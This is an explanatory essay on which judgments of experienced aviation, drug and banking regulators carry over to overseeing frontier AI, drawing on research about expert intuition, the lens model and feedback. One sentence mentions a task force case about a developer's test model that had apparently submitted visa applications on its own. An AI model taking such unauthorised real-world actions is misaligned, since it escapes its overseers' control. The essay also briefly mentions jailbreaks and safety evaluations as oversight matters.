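# Which skills of experienced regulators carry over to overseeing advanced AI

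## What regulators judge, and who is being asked to judge AI

Regulators inspect, review, supervise or investigate companies for a public agency. Much of their work is judgment. An aviation regulator decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers, a drug reviewer decides whether a medicine does more good than harm, and a bank supervisor decides whether a lender could survive a bad year. Governments are now asking people from such fields to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or to help design the agencies that will. This raises the question of which of these regulators' judgments deserve trust in the new job.

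No published study appears to have measured how accurately career regulators judge AI cases. Any answer therefore has to draw on how regulators perform in their own fields, what psychologists know about expertise, and how regulators' existing tasks compare with those of overseeing AI.

### A securities regulator takes on AI

In early October 2026 President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).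 By mid-February 2027 the group is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and work out what the federal government should be responsible for.

Clayton is a former financial regulator. The Department of Justice's *Meet the U.S. Attorney*, an official biography from 2025, lists a first degree in engineering, further degrees in economics and law, and more than twenty years at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Clayton then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, from May 2017 to December 2020, and later became a federal prosecutor in New York. Al Majalla's profile *Jay Clayton* presents this record as preparation for running the intelligence agencies, because all these posts involved managing risk, evidence, institutional authority and competing interests. That may be right, but skills described so broadly would suit almost any senior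 post, and the argument depends on handling evidence about a securities fraud being the same skill as handling evidence about a foreign threat.

The commission's results under Clayton do not settle the matter either. It brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, which led to over $10 billion in penalties and repaid gains. These figures measure how much the commission did, but not how often it picked the right targets or missed worse ones. Chairing an agency also differs from examining a firm. A chair sets priorities and votes on rules and cases that the staff prepare, while an examiner sits in the firm's offices with its records. Clayton has over three years' practice as a chair, which is a reason to trust his judgment more on a chair's work than on an examiner's.

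### Six judgments

"Regulatory experience" covers at least six different judgments. The table gives an example of each from three industries.

| Judgment | Aviation | Drugs | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing an applicant's evidence | Do the manufacturer's tests show that the wing can carry the required load? | Does the trial show a real benefit, or did too many patients drop out to tell? | Does the bank's own model of loan losses rest on sound data? |
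| Reading an organisation | Do the airline's mechanics report their own mistakes? | Does the factory's laboratory throw away results it dislikes? | Do the directors ever challenge the chief executive? |
| Predicting failure | Will the crack in one aircraft appear in the rest of the fleet? | Will a few liver injuries in a trial become many among the public? | Will the bank run out of cash if its largest depositors leave? |
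| Setting a threshold | How rare must a catastrophic failure be? | How much added heart risk must the maker rule out before approval? | How much capital must the bank hold against its loans? |
| Investigating an incident | What caused the crash? | Did a contaminated batch cause a cluster of allergic reactions? | Why did the bank fail, and what did its supervisors miss? |
| Choosing when to intervene | Ground the fleet now, or wait for more data? | Add a warning to the label, or withdraw the drug? | Order the bank to raise capital, or close it? |

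These tasks call on different abilities. A reviewer weighing an application has a fixed set of documents and can reread them. Someone assessing an organisation relies largely on observing people, noticing who answers a question, who looks at whom first, and whether the night shift's account matches the manager's. Predicting a failure requires committing to a claim about the future, whereas someone investigating one already knows the outcome.

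Setting a threshold is partly a choice of values. American guidance for large airliners allows a system to fail catastrophically about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that limit, but choosing the limit also means judging how much risk the public should bear. Long experience applying the limit does not make someone an authority on what it should be.

Regulators also face time pressure when deciding whether to intervene. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Chinese and European authorities grounded the aircraft before the US Federal Aviation Administration did, although all were experienced agencies considering the same two crashes.

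Few regulators practise all six. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, so a certification engineer can retire after thirty years without having led a crash investigation. It helps to know which of these judgments a regulator has made, and how often, before asking whether their skill will carry over to AI.

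### What an overseer of AI handles

People who oversee AI have to judge things less familiar than wings or loans. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that builds it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Evaluators may check whether the model can break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's written account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reports describe things that went wrong, in a laboratory or in public use.

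Each of the six judgments has a counterpart in AI oversight. Weighing an applicant's evidence, for example, means reading evaluation results. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Once models reach the top of a standard test, it can no longer distinguish between them. Testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate means little if the system changes after it is issued. Nguyen and Tabassi have worked on the problem inside government, as chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute. An aviation engineer who moves to AI will find the lack of agreed test methods harder to deal with than the unfamiliar technology.

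Reading an organisation means asking whether the developer follows its own safety framework when a release date is close. Predicting failure means estimating what a model will do once millions of people use it, or once it works with little supervision.

Some rules set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Only a handful of models on the market met that threshold in July 2026. Thomas concedes that the number measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do, and would have the supervising agency eventually replace it with a capability test.

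The task force has already had its first case, which concerned a test model from the developer Anthropic that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the task force's leaders is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

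Officials have also had to decide when to intervene. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Drug regulators and manufacturers regularly have the same dispute, but they argue over trial data in a form both sides accept.

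### Who does the judging

As of early December 2026, several bodies share the work of regulating AI in the United States, and their staff come from quite different backgrounds.

At the federal level, the main instrument is a voluntary accord. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the task force and the companies have since agreed that the companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Many of the first outside judgments under the accord will therefore come from auditors whom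 the developers choose and presumably pay. Financial auditors will recognise this arrangement and its conflict of interest.

In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the federal approach voluntary "in name only". If that is correct, officials are already deciding whether models may go on sale, as a drug agency does with medicines, and outsiders have no published criteria for checking those decisions.

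The government's technical expertise is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI evaluates frontier models before release, develops standards and assesses the capabilities of foreign models. It is not a regulator in the ordinary sense, and its parent institute writes standards but does not enforce them. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, which left it without a permanent head at the time.

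Congress may give CAISI much more to do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration on 4 December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would examine the models. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside the largest banks, and would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, independent verification organisations would do the testing. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE draft would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

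New York has gone further than Washington by passing a statute and creating an office to apply it. The office, known as DIGIT, will report each year on the safety of frontier models and receive developers' incident reports and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. In September Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance and was head of compliance at an AI security company. A compliance officer works for the firm, making sure that it follows the rules and often answering the regulator's questions, so someone with that background may know well where firms cut corners. Enforcement begins in January 2027, so the office does not yet have a record to judge.

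The proposals most closely tied to an existing regulator are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and punishes violations, under SEC supervision. Thomas suggested an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Within days it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. The administration's September accord was looser, and all three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

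Thomas's design is still useful because it separates jobs that other proposals combine. Technical staff would write the rules and design the tests, and would cost roughly $1 million a year each. A separate enforcement staff would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and Thomas expects that enforcement, as in finance, would consist mainly of examination. The body's governors would need judgment and practice in adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence. Hassabis envisions leading scientists in those roles, a difference that reflects a wider dispute over whether to hire regulators or AI engineers. Thomas also says the SEC has unmatched experience in supervising bodies like FINRA but lacks the technical expertise to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, and an individual regulator could have the same mix of strengths and gaps.

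### Knowledge, skill and intuition

The six judgments describe what regulators do. The form their ability takes also matters, because a career leaves people with explicit knowledge, practised skill and intuition, and some of these may carry over to overseeing AI better than others.

Explicit knowledge is what a person can state or write down, such as the text of a regulation, the legal meaning of "material" information, or the reasons a trial needs a control group. Practised skill shows in what a person does, such as how an examiner traces a figure in a summary back to the original record, or phrases a question so that an engineer volunteers an awkward detail. The examiner could explain part of this to a trainee, who would still need years of practice. Intuition is a quick judgment whose grounds the person cannot fully explain. For example, a bank examiner may spend a morning at a lender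 and feel that something is wrong well before finding the bad loans. Psychologists commonly explain such feelings as recognition: the situation resembles earlier ones in memory, so the person reaches the same judgment again.

A single task can involve all three. A drug reviewer knows the rules on missing data, is skilled at rerunning a company's analysis from the raw figures, and has a hunch that one hospital's results are too uniform.

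Regulators tend to notice gaps in their explicit knowledge. A bank examiner who has never learned how developers train a model is likely to realize this in the first meeting, and can take a course. Regulators find it harder to judge their own skill, although a colleague can watch them conduct an interview at an AI company and see whether their questions draw out useful information. Misplaced intuition is the hardest to notice. An inspector who has learned over many years that tidy incident logs are a sign of a well-run factory may feel much the same reassurance on seeing a tidy log at an AI developer, whether or not tidy logs have anything to do with safe models.

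## Whether the environment offers reliable signs

An inspector who finds a tidy incident log reassuring is relying on a cue, an observable sign of something harder to observe. The first requirement for trusting that reassurance is that factories with tidy logs have fewer accidents, because only then can an inspector learn to use the cue. Without that relationship, even thirty years of reading logs cannot teach an inspector to tell a safe factory from a dangerous one.

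In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid when signs that anyone could in principle check have a stable relationship with what happens next, or with what happens if someone acts. Both kinds matter to a bank supervisor. Falling deposits may predict that a bank will fail, and the bank's remaining capital may predict whether an order to raise more will save it.

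An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker players do not know which card will come next, but Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because the odds are stable and players who learn them place better bets, even though they still lose many hands. Share prices do not offer similarly reliable signs, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

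In much regulatory judgment, as in poker, a good decision can turn out badly. A drug reviewer who worries about signs of liver damage in a trial will sometimes delay a harmless medicine, but the worry is still sound if drugs with those signs injure patients more often than drugs without them. One bad call or one famous good one is therefore poor evidence of a regulator's skill.

### Why some intuitions are skilled

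Kahneman and Klein came from opposing schools of research. Klein belongs to naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people at work and tend to admire them. Kahneman helped found the heuristics and biases school, whose researchers compare people's judgments with statistical rules and tend to find errors.

In early work, Klein and colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders considered only one option at a fire, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. A commander thought of a plan, imagined carrying it out, and adjusted it or tried the next if he or she foresaw it failing. Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers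 went through past cases with them in detail and drew out a list of cues, some missing from the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an excellent nurse from an adult ward might have mistaken a sick baby for a healthy one.

The skeptical tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information and predicted better in almost every case. Kahneman read Meehl's book a year later, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt sure how each candidate would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value,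 but he still felt certain of them. He called this the illusion of validity.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts and found that they mostly did not. Both explain skilled intuition as recognition, a view they take from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. On this view, an intuition can be skilled only if the environment contains valid cues and the person has had enough practice and clear enough feedback to learn them. Burning buildings give warnings before they collapse, and fire commanders have seen many such buildings. By contrast, Kahneman's field tests and interviews apparently revealed very little about how someone would lead soldiers.

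People who lack skill still have intuitions, which makes intuitions hard to police. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. Similarly, an examiner asked whether a company is safe could instead judge whether its managers seem competent.

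The nurse's intuition feels no different from the guess about Julie. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends much more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Five reports that all rest on one flawed test may inspire more confidence in an application than two independent tests that disagree slightly.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. In a 1977 study, it rained on 90 percent of the occasions when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 90 percent. Their confidence is informative because they work with reliable cues and find out within a day whether they were right. An outsider needs to know about these working conditions before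 relying on a forecaster's confidence, and a regulator's confidence about a frontier model needs the same kind of backing.

### Which professions show skill

If skill depends on the environment, experts in some fields should show more of it than experts in others. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) used this idea to explain why cognitive scientists had found experts impressive while decision researchers had found them disappointing. The cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on stable problems, such as physicists, whereas the decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists.

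Shanteau's review found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

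Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups.

| Experts tend to perform well when | Experts tend to perform poorly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge objects | they judge behavior |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect very few |
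| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | it is not |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is |
| the problem divides into parts | it does not |
| decision aids are common | they are rare |

Among the successes, the grain inspector is the closest to a regulator, and the job has nearly everything in the left-hand column. Some work in larger agencies does too. An aviation engineer who checks a wing for metal fatigue is judging an object, has seen many similar ones and can measure the crack. By contrast, a bank examiner who asks whether the directors would ever overrule the chief executive is judging the behavior of a group unlike any other, and may never learn the answer.

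The lists are limited as evidence. The favorable features tend to occur together, so comparing professions cannot show which feature matters most. The features can also change, since a profession that builds decision aids and keeps records of its results moves some of its tasks from the right-hand column to the left.

Even when work is predictable, experience may not make much difference. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* argues that experts should outperform novices most on moderately structured problems. When a problem is highly structured, a novice can follow the procedure, and when it has no structure, the expert has little to go on. In an experiment with a moderately ill-structured problem, experts selected fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did, and made more accurate judgments. This suggests that long experience should help regulators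 most with moderately structured problems, such as a drug trial with several irregularities that no checklist covers.

### Assessing one judgment at a time

The three professions on both of Shanteau's lists illustrate what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others. Auditors may be expert with hard data, such as accounts receivable (the money that customers owe a firm), and do much less well with soft data, such as signs of fraud. This difference makes sense, because an auditor can check accounts receivable by asking customers what they owe, while signs of fraud are fainter, the culprits try to hide them, and an auditor who misses a fraud may never hear of it. Kahneman and Klein took the auditor example from a personal communication by Shanteau, so it is an informed observation that carries less weight than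 a measured comparison. Their example of weather forecasters, who predict rain and temperature better than hail, comes from published research.

Kahneman and Klein believe that professionals are usually expert in some of their tasks but not others. Skill may also vary within a single judgment. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, divided audit judgments into components, such as selecting which cues to consider, and argued that an experienced auditor's knowledge of a task may help more with some components than with others.

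Accuracy also varies widely between similar tasks in the same field. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) collected studies that correlated professionals' judgments with what later proved true. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in how the two rise and fall, and 0 means no relationship. In finance, where both groups read financial profiles, the correlation was 0.51 for 43 bank loan officers judging which large companies had gone bankrupt and 0.12 for 38 security analysts predicting the returns on securities. In medicine, nine physicians who estimated the likelihood of serious coronary artery disease reached 0.47, while three pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides did no better than chance at predicting survival. Some of these groups are very small, but the results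 vary too much within each field to predict accuracy well from the field alone.

Larrick and Feiler show that an expert can be skilled at answering one question but not a slightly different one. A financial analyst can value a company's shares well, because earnings and the prices of similar firms are good guides. Predicting how the price of those shares will change is nearly impossible, even for the same analyst with the same documents, because the price already reflects what analysts know.

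Expertise should therefore be assessed one kind of judgment at a time. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) reach this conclusion about the courts, arguing that researchers should study expert performance through the specific tasks experts carry out. An AI agency that is hiring could check a claim such as "has rated the quality of lenders' risk models 150 times, and knows how those lenders fared", whereas "twenty years in bank supervision" is too broad to evaluate.

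### The lens model

Psychologists can measure how far a judgment's accuracy depends on the judge and how far on the environment. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared cues to a lens, because a judge can see the outcome only through them. Suppose a supervisor rates 100 banks for risk and a researcher later records how much trouble each one got into. The researcher fits one formula that predicts the trouble from cues such as capital, bad loans and deposit growth, and another that predicts the supervisor's ratings from the same cues. Comparing the formulas shows whether the supervisor gave each cue about the weight it deserved.

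The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker published in this form in 1964, combines the results:

r<sub>a</sub> = G · R<sub>e</sub> · R<sub>s</sub> + C · √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

| Term | Name | What it measures in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| r<sub>a</sub> | Achievement | The correlation between the supervisor's ratings and the trouble the banks got into |
| G | Matching | The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the supervisor weights the cues as the environment does |
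| R<sub>e</sub> | Environmental predictability | The correlation between the trouble and the best linear prediction of it from the cues |
| R<sub>s</sub> | Consistency | The correlation between the supervisor's ratings and the best linear prediction of them from the cues |
| C | Unmodeled knowledge | The correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is positive if the supervisor knows something useful that the formulas lack |

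R<sub>e</sub> measures the validity of a given set of cues. The first half of the equation multiplies three terms, so a low value for any one of them lowers the product. The second half covers knowledge outside the formulas, and the square roots limit its effect when the formulas fit well. If R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub> are both 0.8, each root equals 0.6, and even a large C of 0.5 adds only 0.18 to achievement.

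An invented example shows what can happen when a regulator changes fields. C is zero throughout to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column converts achievement into the percentage of randomly chosen pairs of cases in which the regulator would rate the riskier case as riskier. These percentages assume that ratings and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Situation | G | R<sub>e</sub> | R<sub>s</sub> | r<sub>a</sub> | Pairs ranked correctly |
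|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the home field | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 70% |
| On arrival in the new field | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 55% |
| After full relearning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 62% |

On arrival in the new field, the regulator's judgments are barely better than chance. The regulator still weights the cues in ways that suited the old field, so matching has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. The new field's cues are also less predictive for anyone who uses them. The regulator's consistency has not changed. A regulator can apply an unsuitable rule as consistently as a good one, and colleagues may mistake that consistency for competence.

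Training can improve only the matching. Once the regulator weights the new cues as well as they weighted the old ones, achievement rises to 0.36, which recovers about half of what was lost in the move. Training cannot recover the other half because the field limits achievement. Even someone with perfect matching and perfect consistency would reach only 0.5, the value of R<sub>e</sub>, and would still rank a third of the pairs wrongly.

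An agency with legal powers can also demand new signs, which may raise R<sub>e</sub>, the measure of how well the available signs predict the outcome. When aviation authorities required airlines to carry flight recorders, crash investigators gained evidence that experience could not have given them. If the signs available for frontier models turn out to be weak, better measurements may improve oversight more than better judgment would.

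### What five decades of studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), gathers the lens model studies published since 1954, covering 259 task environments and nearly 320,000 individual judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and unmodeled knowledge 0.05. Matching averaged 0.88 when judges had two or three cues but 0.71 when they had more, and an examiner at a bank or an AI developer has dozens.

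These averages probably overstate how good human judgment is outside the laboratory. About four-fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, and many offered only two or three cues. People also matched predictable and unpredictable environments about equally well, which seems to contradict Kahneman and Klein's view that skill cannot develop where validity is very low. However, average predictability was near 0.8, so most of these environments were much more predictable than the stock market. People may be able to learn weak but steady patterns and still be unable to develop skill where there are no patterns.

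Karelaia and Hogarth then revised the analysis to cover 249 environments from 86 papers. They reported in a newsletter, which the Brunswik Society (2022) has posted online, that experts matched their environments no better than novices did, although there was some evidence that experts applied their rules more consistently. They counted as experts people who already knew the task and had made similar judgments. Larrick and Feiler reserve the word for people who can repeat their superior performance. Experts in this stricter sense may still match their environments better than novices do, but the finding shows that familiarity with a task, which is what a regulator's years of service measure, does not by itself produce a better weighting of the evidence.

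The revised analysis also found that people improved when researchers gave them task information, meaning facts about how the cues relate to the outcome. Describing people's own habits to them did not help. Outcome feedback alone, which means telling people after each case what happened, made them less consistent and left their accuracy unchanged. In an uncertain environment a single outcome is partly luck, so people who revise their rule after every surprise are responding partly to chance.

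This finding fits poorly with the importance that Kahneman and Klein give to rapid feedback on results. The amount of practice may account for some of the difference. The learning studies in the working paper gave participants about 100 trials on average, whereas a weather forecaster makes predictions every day for years. Few regulators see outcomes that often, so the practical course is to give them the task information directly. A new bank examiner would probably learn more from a table of the ratios that preceded several hundred bank failures than from following what happens to the next ten banks.

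Inconsistency alone makes judgments less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They gave the same answer to the same scores every time, though they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. In the home-field example above, a formula that applied the regulator's weights with perfect consistency would raise achievement from 0.58 to 0.72.

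In Karelaia and Hogarth's revised analysis, unaided judges beat linear models of their own judgments in only 30 of 236 studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found the models more accurate overall, but found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or the judge's expertise. These models still need a measurable outcome and many similar cases. Bank supervisors have both for ordinary bank failures, but overseers of frontier models have very few comparable cases.

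### Objections to relying on validity

Nobody can tell in advance how reliable a new field's signs will be, as Kahneman and Klein concede. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a long study of expert political forecasts, the result was not obvious. Fifteen years later it was clear that the experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this steady failure as a sign that the events themselves are unpredictable. The inference is reasonable, but it required years of scored forecasts, which a new field does not have.

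Failure can also mean that nobody has yet found the right cue. Before researchers interviewed the nurses, anyone who relied on the medical literature would have thought early infection in newborns was harder to detect than it was. A researcher who calculates R<sub>e</sub> has the same problem, because the result depends on which cues the formula includes. For frontier models, there is no long record of predictions and outcomes from which to calculate R<sub>e</sub>. The 0.5 in the example is an assumption. The true figure could be higher or lower, and it will differ from one judgment to the next.

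Shanteau's features still allow a rough ranking. Evaluators can repeatedly test whether a model can break into a particular test network, measure the results and check the answer within days. A forecast of whether the model will contribute to a disaster in the next five years concerns a single future, in which people and other machines react to events. Regulators' judgments are unlikely to be equally reliable on both questions.

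The correlations in the lens model also leave out things that matter to a regulator. A supervisor who rates every bank two grades too safe would intervene too late every time, but the ratings can still correlate perfectly with the outcomes because the banks are in the right order. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the method also treats errors in either direction as equally serious, which may not suit real decisions. Drug agencies, for instance, rarely consider delaying a good medicine as serious as approving a dangerous one.

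Naturalistic researchers would add that a linear formula misses much of what experts contribute. Klein considers noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, sense that a patient's symptoms match none of the usual diagnoses and start a deliberate search for the true one. Karelaia and Hogarth's revised analysis, however, found that experts relied no more than novices did on complex, non-linear ways of combining cues, and the average C was small. But an average over routine cases is a poor test of a skill that matters in one case in a thousand. If a drug reviewer agrees with the formula on 999 applications and spots invented patients in one more, that catch will hardly change the correlation, even if it is the reviewer's most valuable work that year.

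A reviewer has to know what is normal to spot an anomaly, and learns that from hundreds of ordinary applications. A regulator who has just arrived at an AI developer has not yet seen enough ordinary test results to know which ones are strange.

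## What feedback regulators get from their own decisions

A drug reviewer who has read several hundred applications knows what a normal one looks like. To learn which drugs were dangerous, the reviewer also has to find out what happened to the patients who took them. Reviewers who hear about only some of the patients will still draw lessons, which may be wrong.

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognizing typhoid fever early. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, whose appearance he thought was revealing. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because his hands carried the disease from one mouth to the next. Each new case must have made him more confident in his method.

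### Kind and wicked environments

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to explain a distinction that the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced in 2001. In a kind learning environment, people get plentiful and accurate feedback that links each outcome to the judgment behind it, while in a wicked one the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's examples are a weather forecaster, who soon learns whether it rained, and an emergency room physician, who seldom learns how patients fared after they left (quoted in Didau, 2015, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*).

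Validity, unlike kindness, concerns whether the available signs predict the outcome. A field's signs can predict outcomes well, but people can't learn to read them if the outcomes stay hidden.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases a person learns from with the cases where the person later applies the lesson. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. They call the environment kind if the past hires resemble the new applicants apart from random variation, and wicked if the two groups differ systematically. They can differ because the manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. The local university may also lower its standards without the manager noticing, so that new applicants are weaker than earlier ones. Or the firm may give its new hires excellent mentors, whose help makes the test look better than it is.

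More experience reduces the effect of random variation, but it may do nothing about a systematic difference between the cases a regulator has seen and the ones they face. A regulator who has received one-sided feedback for thirty years may therefore be more confident than a colleague with three years of it, but no more accurate. People usually assume that the two sets of cases are alike. Knowing that they differ helps only partly, because it is unclear even in theory how to correct for cases one has never seen.

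### Failures that come late or hardly ever

Regulators often wait years to learn that they made a mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In five years a reviewer may change jobs or forget why a table in the application seemed reassuring. If an engineer underestimates the stress on an aircraft part, it can take even longer for a fatigue crack to reveal the error.

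Many regulators also see very few failures, partly because regulation works. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, counted more than 200,000 examinations of American commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 and about 550 failures, or roughly one per 360 examinations, even though the period includes the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Earlier examiners had even fewer failures to learn from. According to Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, no more than 20 banks failed nationwide in any one year for decades before the early 1980s. They add that a statistical model typically needs 50 to 100 failures to predict them accurately.

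A record without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems. Suppose each case fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is small, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n cases without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

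An inspector who has passed 30 factories without a serious accident at any of them cannot rule out an accident rate of nearly one in ten. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 factories without an accident. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in a thousand, which would mean a thousand cases among a million users. Airlines would have to fly three billion hours without a catastrophic failure of a system to confirm by flying alone that it fails that way no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers therefore rely on component tests and on calculations of how faults combine.

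The rule assumes independent cases, but a regulator's cases often are not independent. A supervisor whose 300 banks all survived a housing boom has learned little about how they would do if house prices fell, because a fall would test them all at once.

### The refusals nobody sees again

A reviewer who refuses a drug rarely learns whether it would have harmed anyone. Suppose a reviewer approves 70 of 100 applications and later learns that 7 of the approved drugs were harmful. The reviewer may well take this 90 percent success rate as a sign of good judgment. But the refused drugs may have been no more dangerous than the approved ones. In that case, 3 of the 30 refused drugs would have been harmful, and the reviewer could have done as well by choosing 70 at random.

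The table compares this reviewer with a skilled one who sees exactly the same results.

| | Reviewer without skill | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drugs among the 70 approved | 7 | 7 |
| Success rate the reviewer sees | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful drugs among the 30 refused | 3 | 20 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 66 | 83 |

The skilled reviewer had a harder set of applications, with 27 harmful drugs instead of 10. Neither reviewer can count how many of the drugs they refused were harmful, so neither can tell from the results which column is theirs. A reviewer whose applicants are mostly careful companies will have a good record almost regardless of skill.

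The feedback also favors caution. If a reviewer approves a harmful drug, patients and journalists will eventually report the harm, but few people notice when a reviewer refuses a good one. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so don't learn whether it is usually safe. A reviewer who has approved one disastrous diet pill may refuse the next five and never discover that four of them were harmless.

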